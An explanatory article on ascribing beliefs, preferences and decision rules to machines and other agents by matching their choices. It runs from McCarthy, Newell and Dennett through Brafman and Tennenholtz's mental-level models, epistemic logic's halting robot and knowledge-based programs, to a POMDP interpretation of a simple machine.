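# Ascribing Beliefs, Preferences and Decision Rules to an Agent by Matching Its Choices

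## What it means to ascribe a model to an agent

Ascribing a model to an agent means assigning it beliefs, preferences and a decision criterion (a rule for choosing under uncertainty) based on its behaviour. The observer treats the agent *as if* it had these, whether or not its inner workings contain anything like them, and accepts the model only if it predicts what the agent does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. People do this to one another informally all the time. In the 1990s two computer scientists, Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, made it a formal method, with definitions exact enough to prove when such a model exists. They took the idea from earlier work in artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the mathematics from decision theory and from the logic that computer scientists use to reason about what each machine in a network can know.

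### One thermostat, two descriptions

A thermostat switches the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, switches it on when the room is a degree below, and leaves it as it is in between. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the AI pioneer McCarthy (1979) described this mechanism in terms of beliefs and a goal. The thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and its one goal is that the room should be OK. When it believes the room is too cold or too hot, it sends the furnace a message to that effect.

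McCarthy conceded that nobody needs the second description to understand a thermostat. He chose the example partly to provoke, and partly because such a simple device shows clearly what the ascription involves. McCarthy (1983) later wrote that leaving out the easy cases would be like starting the number system at two because nobody needs to count nothing or a single thing.

Even here the second description has some use. The same three beliefs and goal apply to thermostats that measure temperature in different ways, even when their parts have little in common. The vocabulary also helps with repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, the first question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat wrongly "believed" that the water was. Neither was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water, but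 a valve had stuck. Each hypothesis pointed to a different part of the system and could be framed without tracing the wiring.

McCarthy called an ascription *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, work out its past or future behaviour, or repair or improve it. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is easily legitimate but only modestly useful. McCarthy held that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, but most useful for things whose structure the observer hardly knows.

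### Why bother when the code is available

McCarthy gave reasons to ascribe beliefs even to a program whose complete listing the observer has. The code determines the program's behaviour in any given environment, and a simulation could reproduce that behaviour without mentioning belief. But someone who has the listing usually cannot see the program's state at a given moment, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what they can find out about it. The simulation might run a billion times too slowly, or require facts about the environment that nobody has in usable form, while a forecast from ascribed beliefs might need no computer at all. Ascribed beliefs may also support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.

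His other reasons concern the people who work with the program. They may find beliefs and goals easier to understand than the program's listing, and the designer probably had something like them in mind. A programmer can therefore first diagnose a fault as a false belief, then read only the code needed to find out how the program represents that belief and what caused it. The difference between two programs may also be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

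Ascribing beliefs and goals to an agent rests on the limits of observers, as McCarthy himself said. Someone who wants to know the outcome of a program can ignore the circuits underneath, because the program determines the result. The beliefs and goals ascribed to people do not determine their behaviour in that way, so some of what people do cannot be predicted from them, even if the level below is fully deterministic.

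To limit what an observer can ascribe, McCarthy listed criteria for criticising a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and should change in reasonable ways as information comes in. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets account for the behaviour equally well, the smaller is better, so an observer should ascribe no beliefs to a stone. McCarthy admitted that the criteria were vague, but he doubted that radically different ascriptions would satisfy them equally well for any system of practical interest. He compared this to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that a solution is the only one, but a second solution almost never turns up unless the text is very short.

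### Newell's knowledge level and Dennett's stance

Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, came closer to a law of behaviour. Engineers already describe a computer at several levels, from electronic devices through logic circuits up to programs. Newell proposed one more level above the program, where a description specifies only what the agent knows, its goals and the actions it can take. The one rule connecting them, the *principle of rationality*, is that an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Knowledge is then whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that this rule yields its behaviour. Unlike the usual definition, this one starts from the behaviour that knowledge has to explain and doesn't specify how the agent stores that knowledge.

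Newell acknowledged that the rule often fails to predict what an agent will do. His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a man must open one of two doors. A tiger is behind one, and a woman whom he will marry is behind the other. The princess who loves him knows which is which, and she nods towards a door. A complete account of her knowledge and goals would not reveal which door she chose, because her goals conflict and nothing in the account ranks them. Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete for this reason. It is useful for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house, but not for predicting whether they remember a telephone number they have just looked up.

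Newell rejected closing such gaps by crediting the agent with preferences so detailed that they dictate its choice in every possible situation. A model built this way never fails, but it no longer links actions to goals through what the agent knows about its surroundings. Newell thought this amounted to abandoning the enterprise.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had been working on the same idea since *Intentional Systems* (1971). Dennett distinguished three stances towards an object. An observer taking the physical stance explains the object by its physical states, one taking the design stance by what its maker designed it to do, and one taking the intentional stance by its beliefs and desires. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Dennett* describe how to take the intentional stance. The observer ascribes to the object the beliefs it ought to have, then the desires it ought to have, and predicts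 that it will act rationally on them. Dennett holds, in a passage reproduced in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), that some computers are undeniably intentional systems because this stance is the most efficient way to predict their behaviour, whether or not they can think.

Newell saw that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, and that rationality played the same role in both accounts. But Newell held that the knowledge level is as real as anything else, while Dennett treated the intentional stance as something the observer adopts. An observer can use the method without settling this disagreement, because attributing a mental state to a robot doesn't require a commitment to that state being real. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) examines this distinction between attribution and commitment.

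### The parts of the model

McCarthy, Newell and Dennett gave the observer a principle but no procedure. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994), in *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, identified two gaps. The first, grounding, is how a system's program or physical parts connect to the beliefs an observer ascribes to it. The second, adequacy, is when an observer may treat something as having beliefs at all. They addressed the first by tying the model to the agent's actions. In *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) treated the construction of a model as a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for values that meet every requirement at once. The requirements come from the agent's behaviour and the observer's background knowledge. They also proposed two criteria for choosing between models that meet these requirements, so they evidently took the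 problem of rival models more seriously than McCarthy had.

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from the running example in Brafman and Tennenholtz's *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*. A robot has to find a small can, which is at one of three places, A, B or C. The robot can move in any direction and recognise the can from 2 metres away.

The robot's *local state* is all the information it has at a given moment, namely its position reading and whether it has seen the can. The *global state* adds the state of the environment, here the can's actual location. One local state can be compatible with many global states. Before the robot has seen the can, its local state is the same whether the can is at A, B or C, so all three are *possible worlds* at that local state. PW(l) denotes the set of possible worlds at local state l. The robot *knows* whatever is true in all of these worlds.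 If its position reading is perfect, it knows where it is, but until it sees the can it does not know where the can is. The robot's *protocol* is the function that gives its action at each local state, here the direction it heads.

The only mental notion so far is a thin notion of knowledge, which follows from what the robot's sensors and memory can distinguish. *Belief* is the first part that the observer has to ascribe. A belief assignment gives, for each local state l, the set B(l) of possible worlds that the agent treats as plausible. If B(l) contains only the world with the can at A, the robot counts as believing that the can is at A. This belief may be wrong, because the actual world always belongs to PW(l) but need not belong to B(l).

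*Utility* represents preferences as numbers. In the example, a run that ends at the can is worth 30 minus the length of the robot's path in metres. Suppose the robot treats A and B as plausible and plans to go to A first and then, if the can is not there, to B. A is about 11 metres away, and B is 4 metres further on. The plan is therefore worth 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. C does not enter the calculation because the robot does not treat it as plausible.

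To compare plans with several possible results, the model needs a *decision criterion*. Maximin picks the plan whose worst plausible result is best. The principle of indifference picks the plan with the best average result, which is the same as maximising expected utility when every plausible world is equally likely. The two criteria can rank plans differently. A plan worth 16 wherever the can lay would beat the plan above under maximin, because the worst result of the plan above is 15, but lose to it under indifference, because 19 and 15 average 17.

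The agent's actual choice at each local state must be one that the model predicts. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this the agency hypothesis. They expect it to hold for machines because people build devices for a purpose and under certain assumptions, so a device acts as an agent of its designer.

The observer can now infer the robot's beliefs from its path. Suppose the robot sets off up the left-hand side, between A and B. If it had only one place in mind, it would have headed straight there. If it had B and C in mind, it would have kept closer to them, and if it had all three in mind, it would have taken the middle. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that the robot's plausible worlds are A and B. To see why the robot would take this path, assume that B is also 11 metres from the start. The point midway between A and B is then about 10.8 metres away, and from there the robot can recognise the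 can at either place and has 2 metres left to go. The result is about 17.2 in both worlds, which is better than going to A first in the worst case and slightly better on average. The inference depends on the observer fixing the utilities and the criterion beforehand, which also removes much of the freedom that Newell objected to.

### Predicting, explaining and designing

Brafman and Tennenholtz predict an agent's next action in three steps: ascribe beliefs from its actions so far, revise them to reflect what it has since observed, and work out which action looks best given the revised beliefs. The robot should keep to its path until it can see whether the can is at A or B. If it sees the can at B, the only world it still considers plausible is the one with the can at B, and it should turn right. The second step adds the assumption that later beliefs follow in some regular way from earlier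 beliefs and new information. Without this assumption, an observer could match every past choice with a fresh set of beliefs and predict almost nothing about the next one. For prediction, it does not matter how the robot revises its beliefs internally. It could use what they call "some complex assembler routine".

When a model is meant to explain an agent's behaviour, it often does matter whether the model matches the agent's internal workings. McCarthy's programmer who traces a fault to a program's false belief still has to find out how the program represents that belief, and a model that only predicts the faulty output would be little help with the repair. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wants an explanation to show what varied behaviours have in common. An animal looks for food in many ways, set off by different sensory inputs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett doubts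 that physiology would reveal anything these behaviours share that other behaviour lacks, whereas the description "seeking food" does. By this test, there is little to explain in a single thermostat, which closes one switch for one kind of cause, and rather more in the whole variety of thermostats McCarthy had in mind.

A designer has no existing behaviour to match and wants to know how the agent ought to choose. In *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996) distinguish this question from the modeller's, although the same theorem can help answer both. Modellers can learn from it which agents act as if they used maximin, and designers what using maximin commits an agent to. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider maximin a reasonable criterion, with some reservations.

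They can also save designers storage. For example, a robot may only have to choose between setting out and staying put, where the can may be in any of 20 places and the robot's information may narrow these down to any non-empty subset. A table listing an action for every state of information would have 1,048,575 rows. A maximin model needs only 40 utilities, one for each action in each place, and computes the choice when the robot needs it. Only protocols that meet certain conditions can be compressed like this. The proof also assigns utilities to pairs of actions and states and builds them from the protocol itself, which brings back Newell's complaint about preferences made to fit. This is harmless for a designer who wants a shorter program, but an observer would need some further reason to believe that the 40 numbers describe what the robot wants.

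## Describing what the agent can know and do

Before ascribing beliefs or preferences, an observer needs a description of the agent that mentions neither. It lists the situations the agent can be in, the information it has in each, and the actions open to it. The agent's knowledge then follows by definition. A mistake in the description is easy to miss because the resulting model can still fit the agent's choices, and the mistake then looks like a strange belief or preference.

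### States, actions and runs

Brafman and Tennenholtz define an agent as a set of local states and a set of actions. The environment has its own set of states, and the possible worlds are the global states that can occur. For example, if a robot's position sensor is perfect, no possible world has the robot at position 3 with a reading of 7.

The description also needs a *transition function*, which maps a global state and an action to the next global state, and a set of *initial states*, the worlds in which the agent may start. A *run* is a sequence of worlds that begins in an initial state and in which each later world results from some action in the one before.

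In this set-up the agent's actions have fixed effects and the environment never acts. *Reasoning about Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the standard textbook on the subject, lets the environment act as well. All the participants act at once, and the transition function takes the whole combination of actions, since the effect of one can depend on the others. For example, when two people pull on opposite sides of a door, its movement depends on both pulls. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that a model can represent the environment's actions with richer states instead. If the environment may or may not push a robot in the next minute, the modeller can treat the push as a fact about the initial state that the robot cannot observe. This adds states to the model without changing the robot's information.

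The agent knows whatever holds in every world in PW(l). Whatever it knows is true, because the actual world is in PW(l). If it does not know something, it knows that it does not, because its local state, and so its ignorance, is the same in every world in PW(l). This kind of knowledge obeys the system of rules that logicians call S5.

Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (2000), use a simpler version for an agent that chooses only once. In this version, PW(l) contains only states of the environment, so the sets for two local states can overlap. They also assume that every set of environment states is the PW(l) of some local state. Few real sensors meet this assumption. For example, a robot's position sensor that is never off by more than one position cannot leave both 0 and 5 possible while ruling out every position in between. Brafman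 and Tennenholtz say that their results still hold, with small modifications, when there are fewer local states.

### Knowledge without stored sentences

This definition of knowledge came from people who worked on networks and robots. Designers of distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by sending messages, already reasoned informally about what each machine knew. Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) formalized this reasoning in a framework where sending a message changes the system's state of knowledge.

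In robotics, this definition competed with another. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, described the prevailing view that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from other sentences it stores. He proposed the *situated-automata* approach instead. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, defined knowledge by the correlation between the machine's state and the state of its environment. On this view, a machine knows that a door is open if it is only ever in its present state when the door is open. Such knowledge can satisfy the rules of S5 even though the machine stores no sentences. The approach was also used to build machines. According to the overview *Rosenschein and Kaelbling – situated automata*, the designer writes a specification in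 a logic of knowledge and compiles it into a digital machine that contains no symbolic expressions and provably responds within a time limit.

An example from Fagin and colleagues shows how much knowledge a small network can support with a few states. A sender has to get one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose any message. The sender transmits the bit in every round until an acknowledgement arrives. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends an acknowledgement in every round. The sender has four local states, which record its bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. The receiver has three local states, which record whether it has received nothing yet, a 0 or a 1.

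Whenever the receiver is in state 1, the sender's bit is 1, so the receiver knows the bit. Whenever the sender has an acknowledgement, the receiver has the bit, so the sender knows that the receiver knows it. But the receiver never knows whether an acknowledgement got through, because its state is the same either way. Even if it kept track of the sender's silence, it couldn't be sure, because the line might have lost the sender's messages. The sender therefore has knowledge about the receiver's knowledge, even though neither machine contains a model of the other. Fagin and colleagues say explicitly that someone reasoning about the system ascribes this knowledge from outside, and they find it useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires".

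What an agent knows in this sense depends heavily on the description. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) found in *What Can Machines Know?* that the properties of such knowledge depend, often subtly, on assumptions about the system, such as whether it is deterministic.

### The halting robot

A robot starts at position 0 on a track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each time step, the environment either pushes it one position forward or leaves it where it is. Its position sensor is either correct or off by one. The robot can halt for good or do nothing, and it has to halt at position 2, 3 or 4. Fagin and colleagues use this example, and computer scientists have used it since.

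Suppose first that the robot's local state is just its current reading, and that it could have reached any position on the track. A reading of 3 is compatible with positions 2, 3 and 4, so the robot knows that it is in the region. A reading of 4 is compatible with 3, 4 and 5, so it does not know.

Now suppose that the robot also remembers the reading it took one unit of time earlier, and that this was 2. It was then at 1, 2 or 3, so it must now be somewhere from 1 to 4. The current reading of 4 rules out 1 and 2. Only 3 and 4 remain, and the robot knows that it is in the region. The same calculation for other earlier readings gives very different results:

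| Reading one step earlier | Positions compatible with a reading of 4 now | What the robot knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | It is in the region |
| 2 | 3, 4 | It is in the region |
| 3 or 4 | 3, 4, 5 | Neither |
| 5 | 4, 5 | Neither |
| 6 | 5 | It is outside the region |

An observer who sees the robot halt at a reading of 4, one step after a reading of 2, can therefore describe the halt in two ways that fit its movements equally well. If the local state is only the current reading, the robot took a chance, since for all it knew it was at 5. If the local state also includes the earlier reading, the robot knew it was safe when it halted.

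A clock can also add to what the robot knows. If the robot gets a position reading of 4 at time 3, it cannot yet have passed position 3, and the reading rules out any lower position, so the robot knows it is at exactly 3.

What the robot knows also depends on its protocol. The calculations so far allowed the robot to have reached any position, but a robot that halts does not reach every position. Take a robot with no memory and no clock that halts at readings of 3, 4 and 5. Every possible reading at position 4 makes it halt, so it never gets to 5. A reading of 4 then leaves only positions 3 and 4, and the robot knows that it is in the region. If its protocol is changed so that it carries on at a reading of 5, it can read 5 at position 4, move on to position 5, read 4 there and halt outside the region. What the robot knows at a reading of 4 therefore depends on what it would do at a reading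 of 5, which an observer who has seen it halt only once cannot tell. Fagin and colleagues show that the instruction to halt on knowing that one is in the region, an example of what they call a knowledge-based program, consequently fits both a memoryless robot that halts only at 3 and one that halts at 3, 4 and 5. With a clock, only the second fits.

The observer must therefore decide whether the possible worlds include everything the hardware allows or only what the agent's own protocol can lead to. Brafman and Tennenholtz build runs from any of the agent's actions, which suggests the wider set, but they require that the agent could have reached every world in B(l) by following its protocol. This has an odd result for the robot that halts at 3, 4 and 5. When the reading is 4, the robot does not know that it is in the region, because position 5 is still in PW(l). But it believes that it is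 under every permitted belief assignment, because position 5 can never be in B(l).

### Where the description goes wrong

The modeller first has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins. In a network, a buffer that holds undelivered messages can count as an agent or as part of the environment, and Fagin and colleagues accept either. The choice matters more for the robot. If the agent is the control program, its local state is whatever the sensor delivers. If the agent is the whole machine, a modeller might include its actual position in the local state. The robot would then always know where it is, so halting at 5 would look deliberate.

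Other choices are harmless. Fagin and colleagues first leave out of the local state whether the robot has already halted, then include it, and the same two memoryless robots fit the instruction both times. They offer no general rule for what to include, and call finding a good representation of a system "far more of an art than a science". For example, they ask whether a poker player's local state should include his unhappy childhood.

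The modeller must also decide how finely to divide the local states, and the agent's behaviour gives some guidance. A protocol is a function of the local state, so if an agent acts differently in what the modeller has called the same local state, the states may be too coarse. For example, a robot that uses its previous reading might halt at a 4 that follows a 2 and carry on at a 4 that follows a 5. A modeller who records only current readings will see it do both at 4. The modeller could call the robot's choice random, and Fagin and colleagues do allow protocols that permit several actions in one local state, but here the choice would look random only because the modeller left out the previous reading.

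States that are too fine cause the opposite problem. If every local state includes the time, no state recurs within a run, so any sequence of actions is a function of the local state and the warning can never appear within a single run. A language model's full input raises the same difficulty, since it may never repeat exactly. Fine states also make the agent seem to know too much. If the robot keeps a log that its control program never reads, and the modeller includes the log in the local state, the robot counts as knowing things that cannot affect what it does.

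Memory needs particular care because the modeller usually cannot see it. An agent has *perfect recall* if its current local state always determines the whole sequence of its past local states, ignoring immediate repetitions. The sender and receiver in the earlier example have perfect recall even though neither counts its messages, because they retain everything that was ever in their local states. The robot lacks perfect recall because it has only its current reading. Huang and van der Meyden (2011), in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, describe an intermediate case called clock semantics, in which an agent cannot tell two situations apart if its observation and the time are the same in both.

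The difference shows up in behaviour. *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (Gammie, 2025) presents an algorithm, with a machine-checked proof of correctness, that turns instructions about knowledge into working programs, and applies it to the halting robot. In this version, the robot must keep choosing to halt if it wants to stay put. The part of the work called *Theory Robot* shows that a robot with perfect recall halts once it learns that it is in the region and never starts again, while a robot with only a clock and a current reading can alternate between halting and not halting for ever. At position 2, for example, the second robot may read 3 and halt, then read 2, no longer know that it is in the region, and stop halting. An observer who wrongly credited this robot with perfect recall would think it still knew it was in the region, and might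 conclude that it wanted to keep moving.

Perfect recall also requires the agent to have at least as many local states as there are distinct histories it can go through, and over long periods that number can be infinite. Fagin and colleagues suggest assuming perfect recall at first, when it is unclear which information will matter, and then checking how much the agent could forget without invalidating the analysis. An agent can also lose knowledge without forgetting anything. For example, an agent with a clock and perfect recall knows at time 0 that it is time 0, but a moment later it no longer knows this because it is no longer true.

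The list of actions can also mislead. The halting robot does not move itself, so if the modeller lists "stay here" and "go forward" among its actions, every pause that the environment caused will look like the robot's decision. If the modeller wrongly assumes that the robot can reverse, a robot stuck at position 5 will seem to stay there by choice.

The agent must also be able to select each action with the information it has. Game theorists require a player to have the same options at any two points in a game that the player cannot tell apart, as do Fagin and colleagues. If the options differed, the player could use them to tell the points apart. For the same reason, "halt at position 3" is a bad entry in the robot's list, because whether halting amounts to halting at position 3 depends on where the robot is. Brafman and Tennenholtz avoid this problem by treating actions as the basic control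 signals that an agent sends to its motors or other actuators. The agent can send these signals in any state of the world, and that state determines the result.

### Logical omniscience

Even with a careful description, agents know too much under this notion of knowledge. If some facts hold in every world in PW(l), so does everything that follows from them. The agent therefore knows every logical truth and all the logical consequences of what it knows. Philosophers and computer scientists call this *logical omniscience*, and people don't have it. Fagin and colleagues give the example of someone who knows the rules of chess but not whether White has a winning strategy. Limited computing power is one reason, but people also reason badly, or refuse to accept what follows from things they know.

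Fagin and colleagues themselves give the usual reply, which is that the knowledge belongs to the observer's description. Saying that an agent knows something means only that its local state rules out the alternatives, not that the agent has worked this out or could answer a question about it. This seems entirely adequate for the halting robot. A designer can work out which pairs of readings are safe and give the robot a short table, so the robot never has to reason about positions.

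The reply is much less convincing when an agent's choices depend on how well it reasons. Take a chess program whose local state contains the position on the board. The position and the rules determine which moves preserve a forced win, so the program knows which moves those are. If it then plays a move that gives up the win, an observer using this notion of knowledge cannot attribute the mistake to ignorance, and may have to ascribe a wish to lose or a peculiar decision criterion. Replacing knowledge with belief does not help, because B(l) is also a set of possible worlds, so the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. It cannot even believe that 7 times 8 is 54, because this is true in no possible world and Brafman and Tennenholtz require B(l) to contain at least one world.

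Fagin and colleagues describe several ways to weaken the assumption. One gives the agent some sentences and a limited set of rules for deriving more. A student who lacks the rule for subtracting the same quantity from both sides can then know that x + a = b without knowing that x = b − a. Another requires that a statement hold in every possible world and that the agent be *aware* of it. A third counts as knowledge only what the agent's algorithm can compute from its local state.

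de Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, take the first route and make the agent's local state a list of sentences. The agent *explicitly* believes what is on the list and *implicitly* believes what holds in every state that makes the whole list true. Only implicit belief is closed under logical consequence. Their main reason for using lists is size. With four players holding five cards each from a pack of 50, a model that spells out every possible deal needs about 5.5 × 10²³ states.

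All these remedies require facts about the agent's internal workings, such as which sentences it stores or which algorithm it runs. An observer who has only the agent's choices would have to guess those facts too, and each guess is another way to make a model fit the choices.

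## Stating the condition that choices must match

A model fits an agent if, at each local state, the agent's actual choice is one of those the model predicts. The exact form of this condition depends on what the model contains. The simplest version uses only knowledge.

### Acting on knowledge

The halting robot's instruction, "Halt if you know that you are in the region", is a *knowledge-based program*, meaning that its tests can depend on what the agent knows. An ordinary program can test only the local state, for example whether the sensor reads 3. Fagin and colleagues point out that one knowledge-based program can apply to agents in very different circumstances. Suppose a sender must keep sending a bit until it knows that the receiver knows the bit. If the line may lose messages, the sender has to continue until an acknowledgement arrives, but if the line delivers every message immediately,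 it can stop after sending the bit once, without an acknowledgement.

The drawback is that the program and the local state together do not determine what the agent will do. Halpern, in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, describes an agent that sees only the variable y and is instructed to add 1 to y if it knows that x is 0. If x may start at any value, the agent never knows that x is 0, and y never changes. If x can only start at 0, the agent always knows this, and y goes up at every step. The agent starts in the same local state in both cases but acts differently because the possible worlds are different.

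The possible worlds can also depend on what the agent does. The definition is then circular, because the agent's actions depend on its knowledge and its knowledge depends on which worlds are possible. Fagin and colleagues deal with this by starting from a candidate protocol. They work out every run that the protocol can produce, then what the agent knows at each local state if those are the only runs, then which action the program prescribes for an agent with that knowledge. If the protocol takes the prescribed action at every local state that arises, it *implements* the program. Such a protocol is a fixed point, and a program may have none, one, or many.

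The smallest example is an agent with a single bit that starts at 0. The agent can set the bit to 1 or do nothing, and its local state is the bit's value. Its local state doesn't change while the bit is 0, so a protocol that assigns one action to each local state makes the agent set the bit immediately or never.

| Protocol when the bit is 0 | What the agent then knows | "If you know it will at some time be 1, set it to 1" | "If you know it will never be 1, set it to 1" |
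|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to 1 | It will be 1 | Prescribes setting it: match | Prescribes doing nothing: no match |
| Do nothing | It will never be 1 | Prescribes doing nothing: match | Prescribes setting it: no match |

The first instruction therefore has two implementations and the second has none. The second would still have none if the agent chose at random whether to set the bit. The agent would then not know what will happen to the bit, so the instruction would prescribe doing nothing, but under the protocol the agent would still sometimes set it.

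An observer who has the agent's complete protocol can check a match without circularity, because the protocol determines the runs and the runs determine what the agent knows. But a match with the first instruction is of little use, because an agent matches it whether it sets the bit or leaves it alone, so the match can't be used to predict which it will do.

Both instructions mention the future, but this is not essential. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) discusses an agent that cannot observe a variable x, which starts at 0. If the agent knows that x is not 1, it may set x to 3, and if it knows that x is not 3, it may set x to 1. Suppose the agent only ever sets x to 3. Then x is always 0 or 3, so the agent knows that x is not 1 and may set x to 3. It does not know that x is not 3, so it is not allowed to set x to 1.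 The same reasoning, with 1 and 3 exchanged, applies to an agent that only ever sets x to 1.

If the agent had a clock, the program would have only one interpretation. At time 0 the agent would know that x is 0, both tests would succeed, and the program would allow either action. Knapp and colleagues trace this to a general result by Fagin and colleagues. A program has a unique interpretation if, whenever an agent fails to know something, the past already contains a counterexample. This condition is met when every agent can tell the time from its local state. A clock does not help with the instruction to set a bit if it will at some time be 1. That test concerns the future, so setting the bit at once and never setting it are both still self-consistent.

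When the set-up is finite, a computer can check whether a knowledge-based program has any implementation. Huang and van der Meyden (2014) show in *A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge* that the memory this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although the time may grow much faster. They show that the same holds for checking whether every implementation has a desired property. This second check is the useful one when a program has several implementations, because it shows what an observer can predict from the program without knowing which implementation the agent follows.

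### Acting on beliefs and preferences

A knowledge-based program links knowledge directly to actions and does not represent what the agent wants. It also cannot represent an agent's mistaken beliefs, because whatever an agent knows is true. Brafman and Tennenholtz's agency hypothesis replaces knowledge with belief and derives the action from beliefs, utilities and a decision criterion.

The definition starts from B(l), the agent's plausible worlds at local state l. Utility attaches to the whole course of events from the present onwards. Actions have fixed effects, so in each plausible world a protocol leads to exactly one course of events, with one utility. The list of these utilities, one for each world in B(l), is the protocol's *perceived outcome* at l. A decision criterion is then a function that takes a set of such lists and returns the most preferred among them. If PO(P, l) stands for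 the perceived outcome of protocol P at l, and ρ for the decision criterion, the agency hypothesis requires of the agent's own protocol P that, at every local state l,

PO(P, l) ∈ ρ({PO(P′, l) : P′ is any protocol open to the agent}).

In the can example, where utility is 30 minus the metres travelled, going to A first and then, if necessary, to B has the perceived outcome (19, 15) for a robot that treats A and B as plausible. Under the agency hypothesis, this plan is compared with every other plan open to the robot. With B also 11 metres from the start, going to the midpoint gives (17.2, 17.2), which is better, but the robot can do better still by leaning slightly towards A on the way. It can recognise the can from 2 metres away, and if it heads for the midpoint, it doesn't get that close to either place until it arrives. Leaning towards A lets it find out sooner whether the can is there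 and, if not, turn straight away towards B, the only plausible place left.

| Plan | Can at A | Can at B | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A, then to B if necessary | 19 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Head for A, but turn to B on seeing that A is empty | 19 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 17.9 |
| Go to the midpoint, then to the can | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Lean about 2 degrees from the midpoint towards A | 18.2 | 17.7 | **17.7** | 18.0 |
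| Lean about 5 degrees from the midpoint towards A | 18.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 | **18.1** |

The fourth plan is best under maximin, and the fifth is best on average. Both start in a direction between A and B, since A lies about 10 degrees from the midpoint. These directions fit Brafman and Tennenholtz's ascription of {A, B} to a robot on such a path.

They ruled out {B, C}, {A, B, C} and each single place, but did not discuss {A, C}. How safely an observer can exclude these sets depends on where C is. Suppose C lies 4 metres beyond B on the line through A and B. Under maximin, a robot that treats A and C as plausible should set off less than one degree from the best path for A and B. A robot that treats all three places as plausible should do the same, because its worst case is finding A empty and having to go on to C, and it passes close to B on the way. The paths separate clearly only after the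 robot sees that A is empty, when the new headings differ by about 14 degrees. If the can is at A, the robot never makes that turn, and an observer would need very precise measurements of the first leg to tell the three beliefs apart.

### Acting on probabilities

In Brafman and Tennenholtz's model, a world is either plausible or not. The agency hypothesis alone does not connect the beliefs at one local state with those at the next, so Brafman and Tennenholtz add a separate assumption about belief change. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) uses probabilities and includes belief updating in the matching condition.

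Their agent is a machine that receives an input at each step and moves to a new internal state, possibly at random. Its output depends only on its current internal state. The internal state corresponds to the local state and the output to the action. The observer supplies an imaginary decision problem, a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It has hidden states, probabilities for how they change and what the machine senses after each action, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. The observer also supplies an *interpretation map* ψ, which assigns to each internal state m a probability distribution over the hidden states.

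The interpretation has to meet two requirements. The first concerns belief. If the machine takes action a in state m, receives input i and moves to state m′, the new belief must follow from the old one by Bayes' rule:

ψ(h′ | m′) = Σₕ κ(h′, i | h, a) ψ(h | m) / Σₕ Σₖ κ(k, i | h, a) ψ(h | m).

Here κ(h′, i | h, a) is the model's probability that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and input i, and k in the denominator runs over all possible next hidden states. The second requirement is that the output at m must be the action that the optimal policy π* prescribes for that belief, so output(m) = π*(ψ(m)). A policy is optimal if it maximizes expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

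Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise.

Suppose m is 0, so the machine counts as certain that the hidden state is 2. It outputs 1. In the model, the next hidden state is then equally likely to be 1 or 2. The machine next receives input 1, which has probability 0.2 in hidden state 1 and 0.6 in hidden state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hidden state 1 is 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25. The machine only computes 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2, a formula with no hidden states in it. The result is also 0.25, so the machine outputs 2. If the next input is 2, both calculations give about 0.110, and the machine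 goes back to output 1.

The preferences in this example need a correction. Biehl and Virgo list rewards of 4 and −4 for action 1 in hidden states 1 and 2, and of 0 and −3 for action 2. But a machine that is certain of hidden state 1 outputs 2, which would give it a reward of 0 instead of 4. The outputs make sense if the numbers are costs, and the title of Sondik's paper refers to discounted costs. If the numbers are treated as rewards, the beliefs still update perfectly but the choices no longer match, so checking the first requirement alone would not reveal the mistake.

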